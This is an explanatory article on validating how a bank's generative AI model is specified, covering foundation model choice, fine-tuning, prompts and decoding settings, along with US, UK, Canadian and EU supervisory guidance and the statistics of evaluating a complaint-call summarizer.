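# Validating how a generative AI model was specified: foundation model, fine-tuning, prompts and hyper-parameters

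## What a generative model's specification contains

A generative AI model produces new text, code, speech or images. Most companies that use one start with a foundation model, a large model that another developer has pretrained on broad data, and adapt it to a particular job. They may train it further on their own examples, and they write instructions for it and choose the settings under which it runs. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents this approach as the successor to training a specialized system from scratch on large amounts of labeled data.

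The model specification is the full set of choices that determine how the deployed model behaves: the foundation model and its version, any fine-tuning, the prompts and the settings. It is different from the "model spec" that some AI laboratories publish to describe how they intend their models to behave. Each choice can make the output wrong, unstable or unsafe, so someone other than the developer should check it. Banks call this check validation. They have an established routine for it, developed for lending, pricing and risk models, and are now trying to apply it to generative models.

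A bank might use a generative model to write short summaries of customers' complaint calls, a typical use according to Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*. The model receives the transcript of a call and produces a summary, from which complaint staff can see what went wrong for the customer.

### How a language model produces text

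Given a stretch of text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next piece. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". In their simplified example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Software then picks a word and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. If the software picked "all", the model now gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. This repeats until the software picks a special marker for the end of the text.

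The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens match words, but tokens in other languages tend to be shorter. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The probabilities come from a neural network, a web of small computing units whose behavior depends on trained numbers called weights. The network computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 give the four probabilities above.

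The output therefore depends on the weights, the text the model receives, and the rule for picking a token. Every choice in a specification affects the output through at least one of these. A small error can also grow, because the model's output is fed back as input. If the model writes "the bank refunded the fee" when the bank had refused to, that error becomes part of the input for the rest of the summary.

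### The layers of choice

The foundation model supplies the weights. Its developer has usually trained it in four stages, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as pretraining on a very large body of text, instruction tuning on examples of requests and responses, training on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. A bank that uses the model inherits the developer's many decisions and may not be able to inspect the resulting weights. Some developers release the weights for anyone to run, while others offer access only through an app or a programming interface.

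Fine-tuning is further training of the foundation model's weights, or of a small set of added weights, on chosen examples. For the complaint calls, these might be a few thousand transcripts with good summaries. The developers must pick a loss function, the formula that measures during training how far the model's output is from the desired output. They also pick hyper-parameters, which are settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Instruction tuning is also called "supervised fine-tuning", which can confuse readers of vendor documents. The bank's own fine-tuning comes on top of whatever the vendor did.

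A written prompt is the instructions and examples that the developer places before the user's input. Writing it is called prompt engineering. Chat assistants usually have a system prompt, which the software silently adds before whatever the user types. System prompts can be long. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model ran to 1,700 words. A prompt changes only the text the model receives, not its weights, so it is the part of the specification that takes the least work to change and is easiest to change without telling anyone.

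The user's input, here the transcript, follows the written prompt. The developer chooses what reaches the model and in what form, though not what the customer says on the phone. A foundation model accepts only a limited number of tokens at once, so the written prompt and the transcript must fit within that limit together.

Decoding settings control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. The software can always take the most probable token, or it can draw at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. Settings such as temperature adjust how often less likely tokens are chosen in a random draw.

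### Model risk and the people who check for it

The vocabulary of validation comes from bank supervisors. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, defines model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. A model makes an error if its summary of a call reports a refund the customer never got. Even an accurate summary is misused, and creates model risk, if a manager ranks call-center staff for bonuses with it, because nobody designed or tested it for that purpose. A review of the specification deals mainly with error, but reviewers cannot judge a design without knowing how the model will be used.

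Validation is independent review of whether a model is sound and fit for its use. It covers conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Reviewing conceptual soundness means checking whether the design choices are justified. The April 2026 revision of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* includes key modeling choices, assumptions, data selection and the developers' own tests under this heading, though generative AI is outside its scope. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what they should have been. Ongoing monitoring continues after the model goes into use.

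Outcomes analysis is harder for a summary than for a credit score. A lender can check a predicted default against whether the borrower later defaults, but no later event shows whether a summary was right. People have to read the transcript and judge the summary, and the quality of their judgment limits the quality of the analysis.

Banks call the developers who build and test a model the first line of defense, and the validators who review that work and run their own tests the second. To support independence, the Federal Reserve and OCC advised in 2011 that validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it is judged valid. They allowed developers to do some of the validation work, provided that an independent party reviews it critically. Even with separate reporting lines, reviewers need the technical skill to find faults and the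 authority to get them fixed.

### The Wells Fargo framework

Bhattacharyya and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo published their framework in March 2025, as their own views and not necessarily the bank's. They kept the structure of the 2011 guidance and extended it to generative models. Under conceptual soundness they list six reviews: the research literature on the foundation model, data quality, model specification, explainability, fairness, and benchmarking against alternatives. Under outcomes analysis they list five more: performance and replication, robustness, weak spots, hallucination (plausible but false output), and toxic language.

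Model specification is the third conceptual-soundness review, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues associate two risks with it. The first is that development is complicated, since it includes deciding whether to use a pretrained model as it is or a fine-tuned one. The second is that poorly designed prompts can introduce risk. When they describe this second risk, they refer to prompts that users enter, but the requirement they then state covers prompts that developers choose. For the complaint calls, only the developer's prompt exists, because the staff who read the summaries never enter one.

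The requirement itself takes up five sentences. Set against the layers of the specification, it comes to this:

| Layer | Who controls it | Does it change the weights? | What the third review requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Vendor trains it, bank selects it | Yes, before the bank receives it | A discussion of how the bank customized it |
| Fine-tuning | Bank's developers | Yes | Reasons for the hyper-parameters and loss function |
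| Written prompt | Bank's developers | No | Reasons for the choice of prompts |
| User input | Customers and staff, within the developers' limits | No | A check of the model's input-length limit against the bank's own data |
| Decoding settings | Bank's developers | No | Reasons for the settings |

This list of what to ask for is sound and leaves out no layer, but it gives reviewers very little help in using it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues name no test for any of these choices, set no threshold, and do not describe what a good reason would look like. On a literal reading, a developer who writes that the learning rate is the software's default has given a reason. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also treat fine-tuning and prompting as alternatives, but a fine-tuned model usually still runs with a prompt, so a reviewer needs to see both.

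Some of the missing procedure appears under their other headings, as requests a validator can act on. For benchmarking, they suggest comparing the model with one that has a different foundation model or prompt template. They also want evidence that a simpler method would not be good enough, such as extractive summarization, which copies the important sentences from a transcript without generating new text. For replication, they ask developers to record every decoding setting, including those of the random-number generator.

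Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, covers similar ground from a consultant's position. Breeden argues that because vendors disclose so little, institutions should document their fine-tuning data, their prompt engineering and anything else they did after the original training, rather than try to audit a proprietary foundation model. Breeden also considers validation before deployment necessary but insufficient, and would put most of the effort into continuous monitoring. One reason given is that language models keep learning from new data while in use, but most deployed models have fixed weights until someone retrains or replaces them. A stronger reason is that customers will say things that no test set contained. This justifies monitoring but doesn't make the earlier review less useful, because a validator can examine a fixed specification thoroughly before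 anyone relies on it.

### Two meanings of "prompt tuning"

Bhattacharyya and colleagues use "prompt tuning" to mean choosing the text of a prompt, as in "the choice of prompts for prompt tuning", and they present "out-of-box prompt tuning" as the alternative to fine-tuning. Machine-learning researchers usually use the term differently. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* applies it to methods that place trainable vectors (lists of numbers) in front of the input while the model's own weights stay frozen. The result is called a soft prompt, and it can't be read as text. Terminology is often disputed in this young field, and *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, describes conflicting uses even of the word "prompt".

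If the developers of the complaint-call model report that they "tuned the prompt", the validator should ask to see the prompt and ask how they arrived at it. The prompt may be a page of English that a complaints specialist could criticize line by line. It may instead be a file of numbers produced by a training run with its own loss function and learning rate. It may also be text found by automatic prompt optimization, in which an algorithm searches for a prompt that scores well on a set of examples.

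### The complaint-call model and its pass rate

Suppose the bank has 800 transcripts for which reviewers can judge a summary. A summary passes if it captures the key points, misrepresents no fact and reads coherently, and otherwise fails. Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose these dimensions for summaries. The developers compare prompts and settings on a development set of 300 transcripts. The other 500 form a held-out set, which they use only to check the result, not to make any choices. Machine-learning papers often call the tuning data a "validation set", which is confusing in a bank, where validation means the independent review.

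The separation matters because developers keep whichever version scores best. Some of that version's lead on those 300 transcripts will be luck, which will not carry over to the next 500.

Now suppose that 450 of the 500 held-out summaries pass, a rate of 90%. Another 500 calls would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures how much the rate would typically vary from one such sample to the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for scores that are either 0 or 1, where *p* is the pass rate and *n* the number of items:

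SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1/500) ≈ 0.013

The standard error is 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.6 points, to each side of the score, so it runs from 87.4% to 92.6%. If the bank requires a pass rate of 88%, a score of 90% on this test does not establish that the model meets the requirement. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many transcripts.

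The simple interval works less well on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small test sets with known true pass rates. With 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When every item passes, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true rate is still uncertain. The paper recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which behaves better near 0% and 100%. For 450 passes out of 500 the choice hardly matters, since the Wilson interval is 87.1% to 92.3%. It matters more when a validator looks at one kind of complaint by itself, because the sample is smaller. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 30 items and a rate of 88%, where the simple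 interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%.

All these formulas assume that the items were drawn independently from the calls the model will process. If one customer rang six times about the same card, those six transcripts provide less information than six from different customers. Miller found that accounting for such clusters roughly tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test, where many questions shared a passage. A validator should therefore ask how the bank drew its 500 calls before relying much on the 2.6 points.

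The formula also assumes that the reviewers' marks are correct. Reading 500 summaries at ten minutes each takes more than 80 hours, so developers will be tempted to let a second language model do the marking. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows that statistical tests on such marks can produce false findings that look significant, even when the AI judge agrees well with people. Arawjo's remedy is to have people mark a smaller sample as well, use it to estimate the judge's bias, and correct the result.

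Much of the evidence in a specification file will compare one version of the model with another. When two prompts are tested on the same calls, their results tend to be correlated, because a rambling transcript is hard for both. Miller therefore advises analysing the difference between the two results on each item. If each prompt passes about 90% of the 500 transcripts and the correlation between their marks is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if the analyst treats the results as coming from separate sets of calls. Even with the smaller standard error, a two-point lead does not show that one prompt is better.

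## Deciding whether to validate and how deeply

The Wells Fargo framework assumes that a bank will validate its generative models. Thirteen months after it appeared, the US banking agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance it was based on and left generative AI out of the replacement. A US bank that uses a generative model to summarize complaints now has to decide for itself whether to validate the model and how thoroughly.

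### The US guidance before and after April 2026

Bankers call the 2011 guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it. It defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes how specific the old text was in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks were to review every model at least once a year, obtain evidence of how a vendor had developed its product, and keep a contingency plan in case the vendor failed them. The guidance was not formally binding, but examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law, according to another law firm, Davis Polk.

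On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new definition of a model covers only complex quantitative methods. The agencies set no schedule for validation, expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and promise not to criticize a bank merely for departing from it. How much oversight a model needs depends on its materiality, which combines its purpose with its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's decisions. For an immaterial model, a bank can simply list it, monitor its performance and watch for a change in use that would make it material.

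Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". (Agentic systems take actions, such as starting a payment, as well as producing text.) The agencies also tell banks there to use their general risk-management practices to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance does not cover, and say they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that does not validate its summarizer is therefore not departing from any guidance, but it still needs to be able to tell an examiner what it did instead. The OCC was more direct in its 2021 handbook, which stated that risk management should match the risk of the function the AI supports, whether or not the bank classes the AI as a model. The OCC withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk on the same day that it withdrew the 2011 guidance.

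More may follow. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the agencies promised a request for information (a formal call for public comment) "in the near future" on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The request was still a plan in July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

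The passage on vendor models is the most useful part of SR 26-2 for anyone reviewing a model specification. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still want the bank to understand the product's design and performance and to check its results. If the bank has customized the product, sound practice includes "documenting, justifying, and evaluating" the adjustments as part of validation. Fine-tuning, written prompts and decoding settings are adjustments to a vendor's foundation model. Because of footnote 3, the passage applies to them only by analogy, but the analogy is close. The passage also goes further than the Wells Fargo requirement on model specification, under which developers must give reasons for their choices. For example, developers can document and justify a learning rate by recording and explaining it, but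 to evaluate it, someone has to test a different one.

### What the OCC tells its examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, under a bulletin called *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order from autumn 2026, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, together with their promise and growing capabilities. It does not use the term in its usual sense of AI that surpasses people. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 already covers the rest.

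Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework creates no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Banks will read it anyway, because it shows what examiners may ask about. Its central idea is that control should increase with the consequences of failure or misuse, and that technical sophistication is a poor guide to risk. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

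*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarizes the framework's components. The factors for classifying a use include the consequence of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data and the effect on customers. The OCC says tentatively that some model risk management principles "may be instructive", and that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the use, how fast the system changes and how much its output varies. But it lists more independent validation among the controls that a high-consequence use may warrant, so it evidently does not regard validation of generative AI as impossible.

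Quartz (2026) reported in June that other examiners were extending their existing tools for model risk, vendors and consumer protection to cover AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state supervisors, whose members oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for its examiners.

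### Whether a bank can validate a generative model

Banks disagreed about this before the agencies changed the guidance. The trade publication Risk.net canvassed 13 of them for Xiao's *The do-it-all machine* (2026). Only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default, according to Risk.net's summary. The rest, including Citi and JP Morgan, varied their approach with the level of risk. In *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, Risk.net reported that most banks had skipped validation for Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant, and similar applications by classing them as productivity tools.

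The classification had some basis in the old guidance, SR 11-7, which covered methods with qualitative inputs only if the output was quantitative, as Sullivan & Cromwell note. A drafted email is not a quantitative estimate. But the classification is much weaker as an account of risk. If staff refuse a refund because a summary left out the customer's main point, the customer loses the same amount however the bank classifies the software.

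Banks also had a commercial reason. They feared falling behind competitors, and some face hundreds or thousands of proposed applications. This is a fair argument for light review of low-risk uses but a poor one for exempting a whole technology, because the applications that save the most work are often the ones staff rely on most.

The technical objection is more serious. An AI head at a large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model." Validators following SR 11-7 were expected to assess a model's conceptual soundness and to backtest it, which means comparing its past predictions with what happened. A foundation model gives them little basis for doing either, and it may answer the same question differently each time. *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance* says that validators' usual methods assume that given inputs produce a stable, repeatable output.

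Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, accepts that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense but would still validate generative AI. Sharma wants banks to classify both the generative system and each application built on it as models, and to validate them before deployment, so that the normal review process has to address problems such as hallucination and opacity. Sharma does not think validation is enough by itself, and would add a library of approved and validated prompts and human review of the output. Sharma considers human review the most important control against hallucination. This is one specialist's proposal and does not describe practice at Citi, which varies its approach with risk.

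The published evidence for the proposal is thin. Sharma (2026), in *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management*, describes a pilot on 100 excerpts from public financial-risk documents, using a version of GPT-4 from 2023. Structured governance cut the hallucination rate from 14.2% to 3.1%. The pilot shows that controls around a model can reduce its errors, but not that validation before release finds them. Neither rate is strong evidence of how a current model would perform. The 14.2% cannot be a share of 100 excerpts, so the rate must count something smaller, such as statements, or average several runs. In either case the observations are clustered, and the reported p-value of less than 0.001 is reliable only if the analysis accounted for the clustering.

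### Does validating one application avoid the objection?

Some of the reasons for saying that nobody can validate a foundation model do not apply to a review of a single application. A foundation model has no single intended use, so there is no agreed set of outputs to compare it with. The complaint summarizer has one intended use, a fixed prompt, one kind of input and a definition of a pass. Reviewers can judge whether its summary of a particular call is right, which is all outcomes analysis needs.

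Reviewers can also manage variable output at this level by running each transcript several times and measuring how often the result passes. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management* proposes similar measures of stability, agreement with human judgment and variation across prompts, and applies the approach to sanctions screening. Variation makes testing take more work but does not prevent it. Lenders likewise validate default models without knowing in advance which borrowers will default.

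Testing the summarizer still won't explain why the foundation model drops a fact, and the bank usually can't inspect the training data. Banks have long faced hidden methods in vendor products. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest in SR 26-2 that interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical. So the reviewer examines the bank's reasons for choosing this foundation model and leaves the model's internal workings largely unexplained.

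Rare errors are the hardest part, and narrowing the use does little to help. Suppose reviewers look for one serious error, such as a summary reporting a refund that the bank refused, and find none in 500 independent calls. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* calls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the clean result leaves plausible:

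(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/500 = 0.6%

Even if a validator finds no such errors in 500 transcripts, a bank with 2,000 complaint calls a week could still get 12 of them weekly. However good the marking is, a sample of that size can't rule this out.

Testing one application at a time also misses the risks that applications share. If twenty of a bank's applications run on the same foundation model, a flaw in that model or a change by its vendor can affect all of them at once. In SR 26-2, the agencies ask banks to consider such aggregate risk for the models the guidance covers. This gives some support to Sharma's idea of reviewing the underlying system, at least for recording which applications depend on which foundation model and sharing evidence about that model between reviews.

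An open-ended assistant is harder to handle than the summarizer because staff can ask it for almost anything. *Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking* (Gonis, Kalantzaki and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Virgin Money and PwC validated productivity tools one use at a time, including drafting, summarizing documents and email threads, and answering questions about documents. They tested more than a thousand outputs for accuracy, coverage, privacy, robustness and other qualities. Other language models generated synthetic test data and did some of the marking, and subject experts reviewed the results. The exercise has the weakness Arawjo identified in AI judges, and synthetic documents may be tidier than real ones, but it shows that a bank can test something it calls a productivity tool. The findings apply only to the uses tested, so the original objection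 still holds for anything else staff type into the assistant.

The complaint summarizer can therefore be validated, but the validator can conclude only that this specification passes at a certain rate on calls like those in the test. Nobody needs to show that the foundation model is sound in general, but a bank that wants to use it for something else needs new evidence.

### Britain, Canada and the European Union

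CRA says international approaches to model and AI risk are diverging. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes qualitative output, so these banks can't exclude a model on the grounds that it produces summaries rather than numbers. The authority expects independent validation in proportion to a model's risk. Gonis and colleagues designed their tests with SS1/23 in mind.

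Canada's banking supervisor published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, which takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. It applies to banks, insurers and other federally regulated financial institutions, and the supervisor expects them to scale their controls to each model's risk. A US bank could leave a summarizer out of its model inventory, but the same tool would belong in a Canadian bank's inventory.

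Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a company's duties depend on its role and on how it uses the system. The Act lists scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but not summarizing complaints. It also requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to meet duties such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become a provider itself. According to the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and the duties then cover only the modification.

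Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near that. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and suppose the bank fine-tunes all its weights on 3,000 transcripts of 3,000 tokens each, going through them three times:

Original training: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Fine-tuning: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.7 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

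The bank would need about 185,000 times as much training to reach the one-third threshold. If the vendor doesn't disclose its compute and the bank can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. The lowest such figure is a third of 10²³ operations, still about 3,000 times what the bank used. The bank may nonetheless be the provider of the AI *system* it built on the model, a separate role with its own duties. Compute also doesn't measure harm, because a small fine-tuning run can change a model's behavior a great deal. Staying under the threshold settles a legal question, but it doesn't justify a less thorough validation.

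McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* describes European banks that have broadened their definition of a model and, for lower tiers, replaced periodic validation with reviews triggered by particular events. A wider definition brings more applications into the inventory, so sorting them by risk matters more.

### Setting the depth of the review

Consequence, autonomy and reversibility, three of the OCC's factors, are enough to sort most applications. The following procedure combines them. Its levels are a matter of judgment and are not prescribed by any US rule.

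1. Write down the use: who receives the output, what they do with it, and what the bank forbids them to do with it.
2. Rate the worst error the application could plausibly make. An error that wastes staff time calls for a light review. If it could cost a customer money or delay a remedy, begin at standard. If it could do serious or widespread harm, begin at full.
3. Ask whether a person decides what happens before the output takes effect, with access to the source and time to use it. Then ask whether the bank could discover an error and undo it before it did harm. If the answer to either question is no, move up one level.
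4. Have the validators confirm the rating. Developers want to release their application and have a reason to rate it low.

A second "no" at step 3 does not add another level, because a trivial error stays trivial no matter how automated the system is. The procedure agrees with the OCC's example. An internal drafting assistant stays at light validation because staff edit what it produces, while a simple agent that moves money reaches full validation.

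| Depth | What developers provide | What they test | What validators do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Foundation model version, prompt and settings | A small sample, then monitoring | Record the application and spot-check it |
| Standard | A reason for each choice, with results for at least one alternative | Pass rate on a held-out set, with its margin of error | Review the evidence and re-mark a sample |
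| Full | The same, with results for several alternatives | Serious errors counted separately, and extra tests on difficult calls | Run their own tests and approve the release |

The light level matches what the agencies accept for immaterial models in SR 26-2. The application still goes in the inventory, because otherwise nobody would notice when staff started relying on it for something more important.

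In the bank's first design, only complaint staff use the summarizer. The worst plausible error is an omission or a false statement that leads staff to reject a valid complaint. This could cost a customer money, so the review starts at standard. The staff member makes the decision and can open the transcript. The bank keeps the recording, and a customer who objects can have the case reopened, so the review stays at standard.

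That rating depends on whether staff read the transcript as well as the summary. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell when a fact is missing, so their review is a weak control. The validator should find out how often staff open the transcript, perhaps from the software's logs, and whether they must open it before rejecting a complaint. If they rarely open it, the answer to the first question in step 3 is no, and the application needs a full review.

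Suppose the bank also wants to send each customer a message after the call, summarizing the complaint and what the bank has agreed to do. The foundation model would be the same and the prompt nearly the same. The worst error could again cost the customer money, for example if a message says the customer will get a refund that the bank refused, and the customer spends the money. But this version needs a full review, because nobody approves the message before it is sent and the bank cannot recall it. The bank may also not learn of the error, because the customer has no transcript to check the message against.

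The bank should set a separate limit for serious errors, because the ordinary pass rate counts an awkward sentence and an invented refund as one failure each. If it tolerates a serious error in one of every 1,000 messages, the formula used above requires about 3,000 independent calls without one. If reviewers find one serious error, they need about 4,700 calls in total with no second one. At ten minutes a transcript, 3,000 calls take 500 hours to review, although reviewers could work faster if they checked only what the message says the bank agreed to do.

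The bank could also change the design so that the message describes only the customer's complaint, not the outcome. The worst error would then be a confusing message and some extra calls, and the review would start at light and end at standard. Alternatively, the bank could begin with a limited release. SR 26-2 accepts that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, provided it limits the use or monitors it more closely. By analogy, the bank could send the messages for one product only, with the employee who took the call checking each message against the transcript before it goes out. Those checks would count toward the 3,000 calls the full review needs, as long as validators rechecked some of them to see what the employees had missed.

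## Choosing a foundation model and deciding whether to fine-tune it

At the standard level of review, developers give a reason for each choice and results for at least one alternative. Their first two choices are which foundation model to use and whether to fine-tune it. These also take the most work to reverse, because developers write prompts and pick settings to suit a particular model and have to redo both if the bank switches models.

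### What the bank cannot see

Banks usually can't inspect a vendor's training data, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues call testing its integrity "virtually impossible" because there are petabytes of it. They expect its biases to carry over into whatever the bank builds, and the only practical remedy they see is to screen the output with guardrail models (separate models that detect unacceptable text). For a summarizer, validators can also test for bias directly, without access to the training data, by changing the customer's name or way of speaking in a transcript, leaving the facts alone, and comparing the two summaries. For example, the test has found a bias if one customer "claims" to have lost money and the other "lost" it.

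Fine-tuning removes none of these unknowns, because the tuned model starts from the vendor's weights. The bank can inspect what fine-tuning adds, since it knows which transcripts it used and who wrote the example summaries. But it also takes on a training process that can go wrong. If the specialists who wrote the examples tended to leave out complaints about staff, the tuned model will probably leave them out too. The bank can correct that by fixing the examples and training again, whereas it can only work around a fault in the vendor's weights.

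Vendors could disclose much more than they do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they make public. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that drop may reflect new indicators and a different set of companies, but some developers did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data was among the subjects developers disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while a middle group of seven that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 36. IBM's score shows that a vendor can publish most of this information, though not that its models are better at summarizing calls. A validator can reasonably ask other vendors why they don't publish as much.

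Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum for these summaries and covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. None came from the major providers, many of which had released updated models by then.

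That may be changing. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Validators should therefore check again for a summary at each review. Under the law, summaries are meant to be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, so that people such as copyright holders can enforce their rights. Even a complete one therefore won't show a bank whether a particular test question was in the training data.

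### What to request from the vendor

| Request | What it should tell the validator | What it leaves open | How the bank can fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or technical report | Intended uses, known weaknesses, test results | Performance on this bank's calls | Test on the bank's own transcripts |
| Training-content summary | Broad sources of data | Whether test items were in the data | Use private calls recorded after the model's release |
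| Bias and safety evaluations | What the vendor tested, and how | Treatment of this bank's customers | Compare summaries of altered transcripts |
| Input-length specification | The maximum, and any lower recommended maximum | Accuracy on long calls | Plant facts in long transcripts |
| Version and change policy | The exact version, notice of changes, retirement date | The effect of a future change | Repeat the tests when the version changes |
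| Data-handling terms | Whether the vendor keeps the bank's transcripts or trains on them | Whether the vendor complies | No test can; rely on the contract and audits |

A validator may not get all of these. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found that fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had a model card. When a vendor refuses a request, the validator should record the refusal and whether the bank has a test that makes up for the missing information.

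### Test questions that were in the training data

If a test question was in a model's training data, the model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes published scores hard to interpret. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A bank can use public scores to shortlist models, but should choose between them by testing them on its own data.

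The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes a large database of complaints, from which *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) drew 687,241 customer narratives. These narratives are unsuitable for testing a summarizer of the bank's transcripts, although they are free and raise fewer privacy problems. Any vendor could have trained on them, and each one is a written account by one person, while the transcripts record two people talking.

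The bank's own recordings are safer if the bank has never sent them to a vendor that trains on its customers' data. Calls made after the model's release are safer still, since they can't have been in its training data.

When a bank fine-tunes a model, it can cause contamination itself. The transcripts it trains on and the 500 in its held-out set come from the same archive, and a customer who rang six times about one card may have calls in both sets. Developers should put all of a customer's calls in the same set, then search for near-duplicates. Validators can repeat that search because the bank holds both sets.

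### How much text the model can use

A model's input-length limit, also called its context window, usually has to cover the summary and any reasoning the model writes first, as well as the prompt and the transcript. People in conversation speak about 150 words a minute, or roughly 200 tokens, so a 15-minute call takes up 3,000 tokens and a 90-minute call 18,000. Suppose the prompt contains 1,000 tokens of instructions and three example calls with their summaries, at 3,200 tokens each. For a 90-minute call and a 200-token summary, the total is:

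1,000 + (3 × 3,200) + 18,000 + 200 = 28,800 tokens

Many current models have room for a long call transcript, but older and smaller ones may not. Liu, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Decision Models for Financial NLP*, ran FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, with a limit of 512 tokens, or about two and a half minutes of a phone call. For two larger models, they shortened any transcript longer than 31,000 tokens.

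The validator needs to know what the software does with a call that is too long for the model. Some programs return an error, while others cut off the excess without warning. Losing the end of a complaint call would be especially harmful, because that is often where the employee tells the customer what the bank will do. The validator can test for this by adding a distinctive sentence to the end of the longest transcript and seeing whether the summary reflects it.

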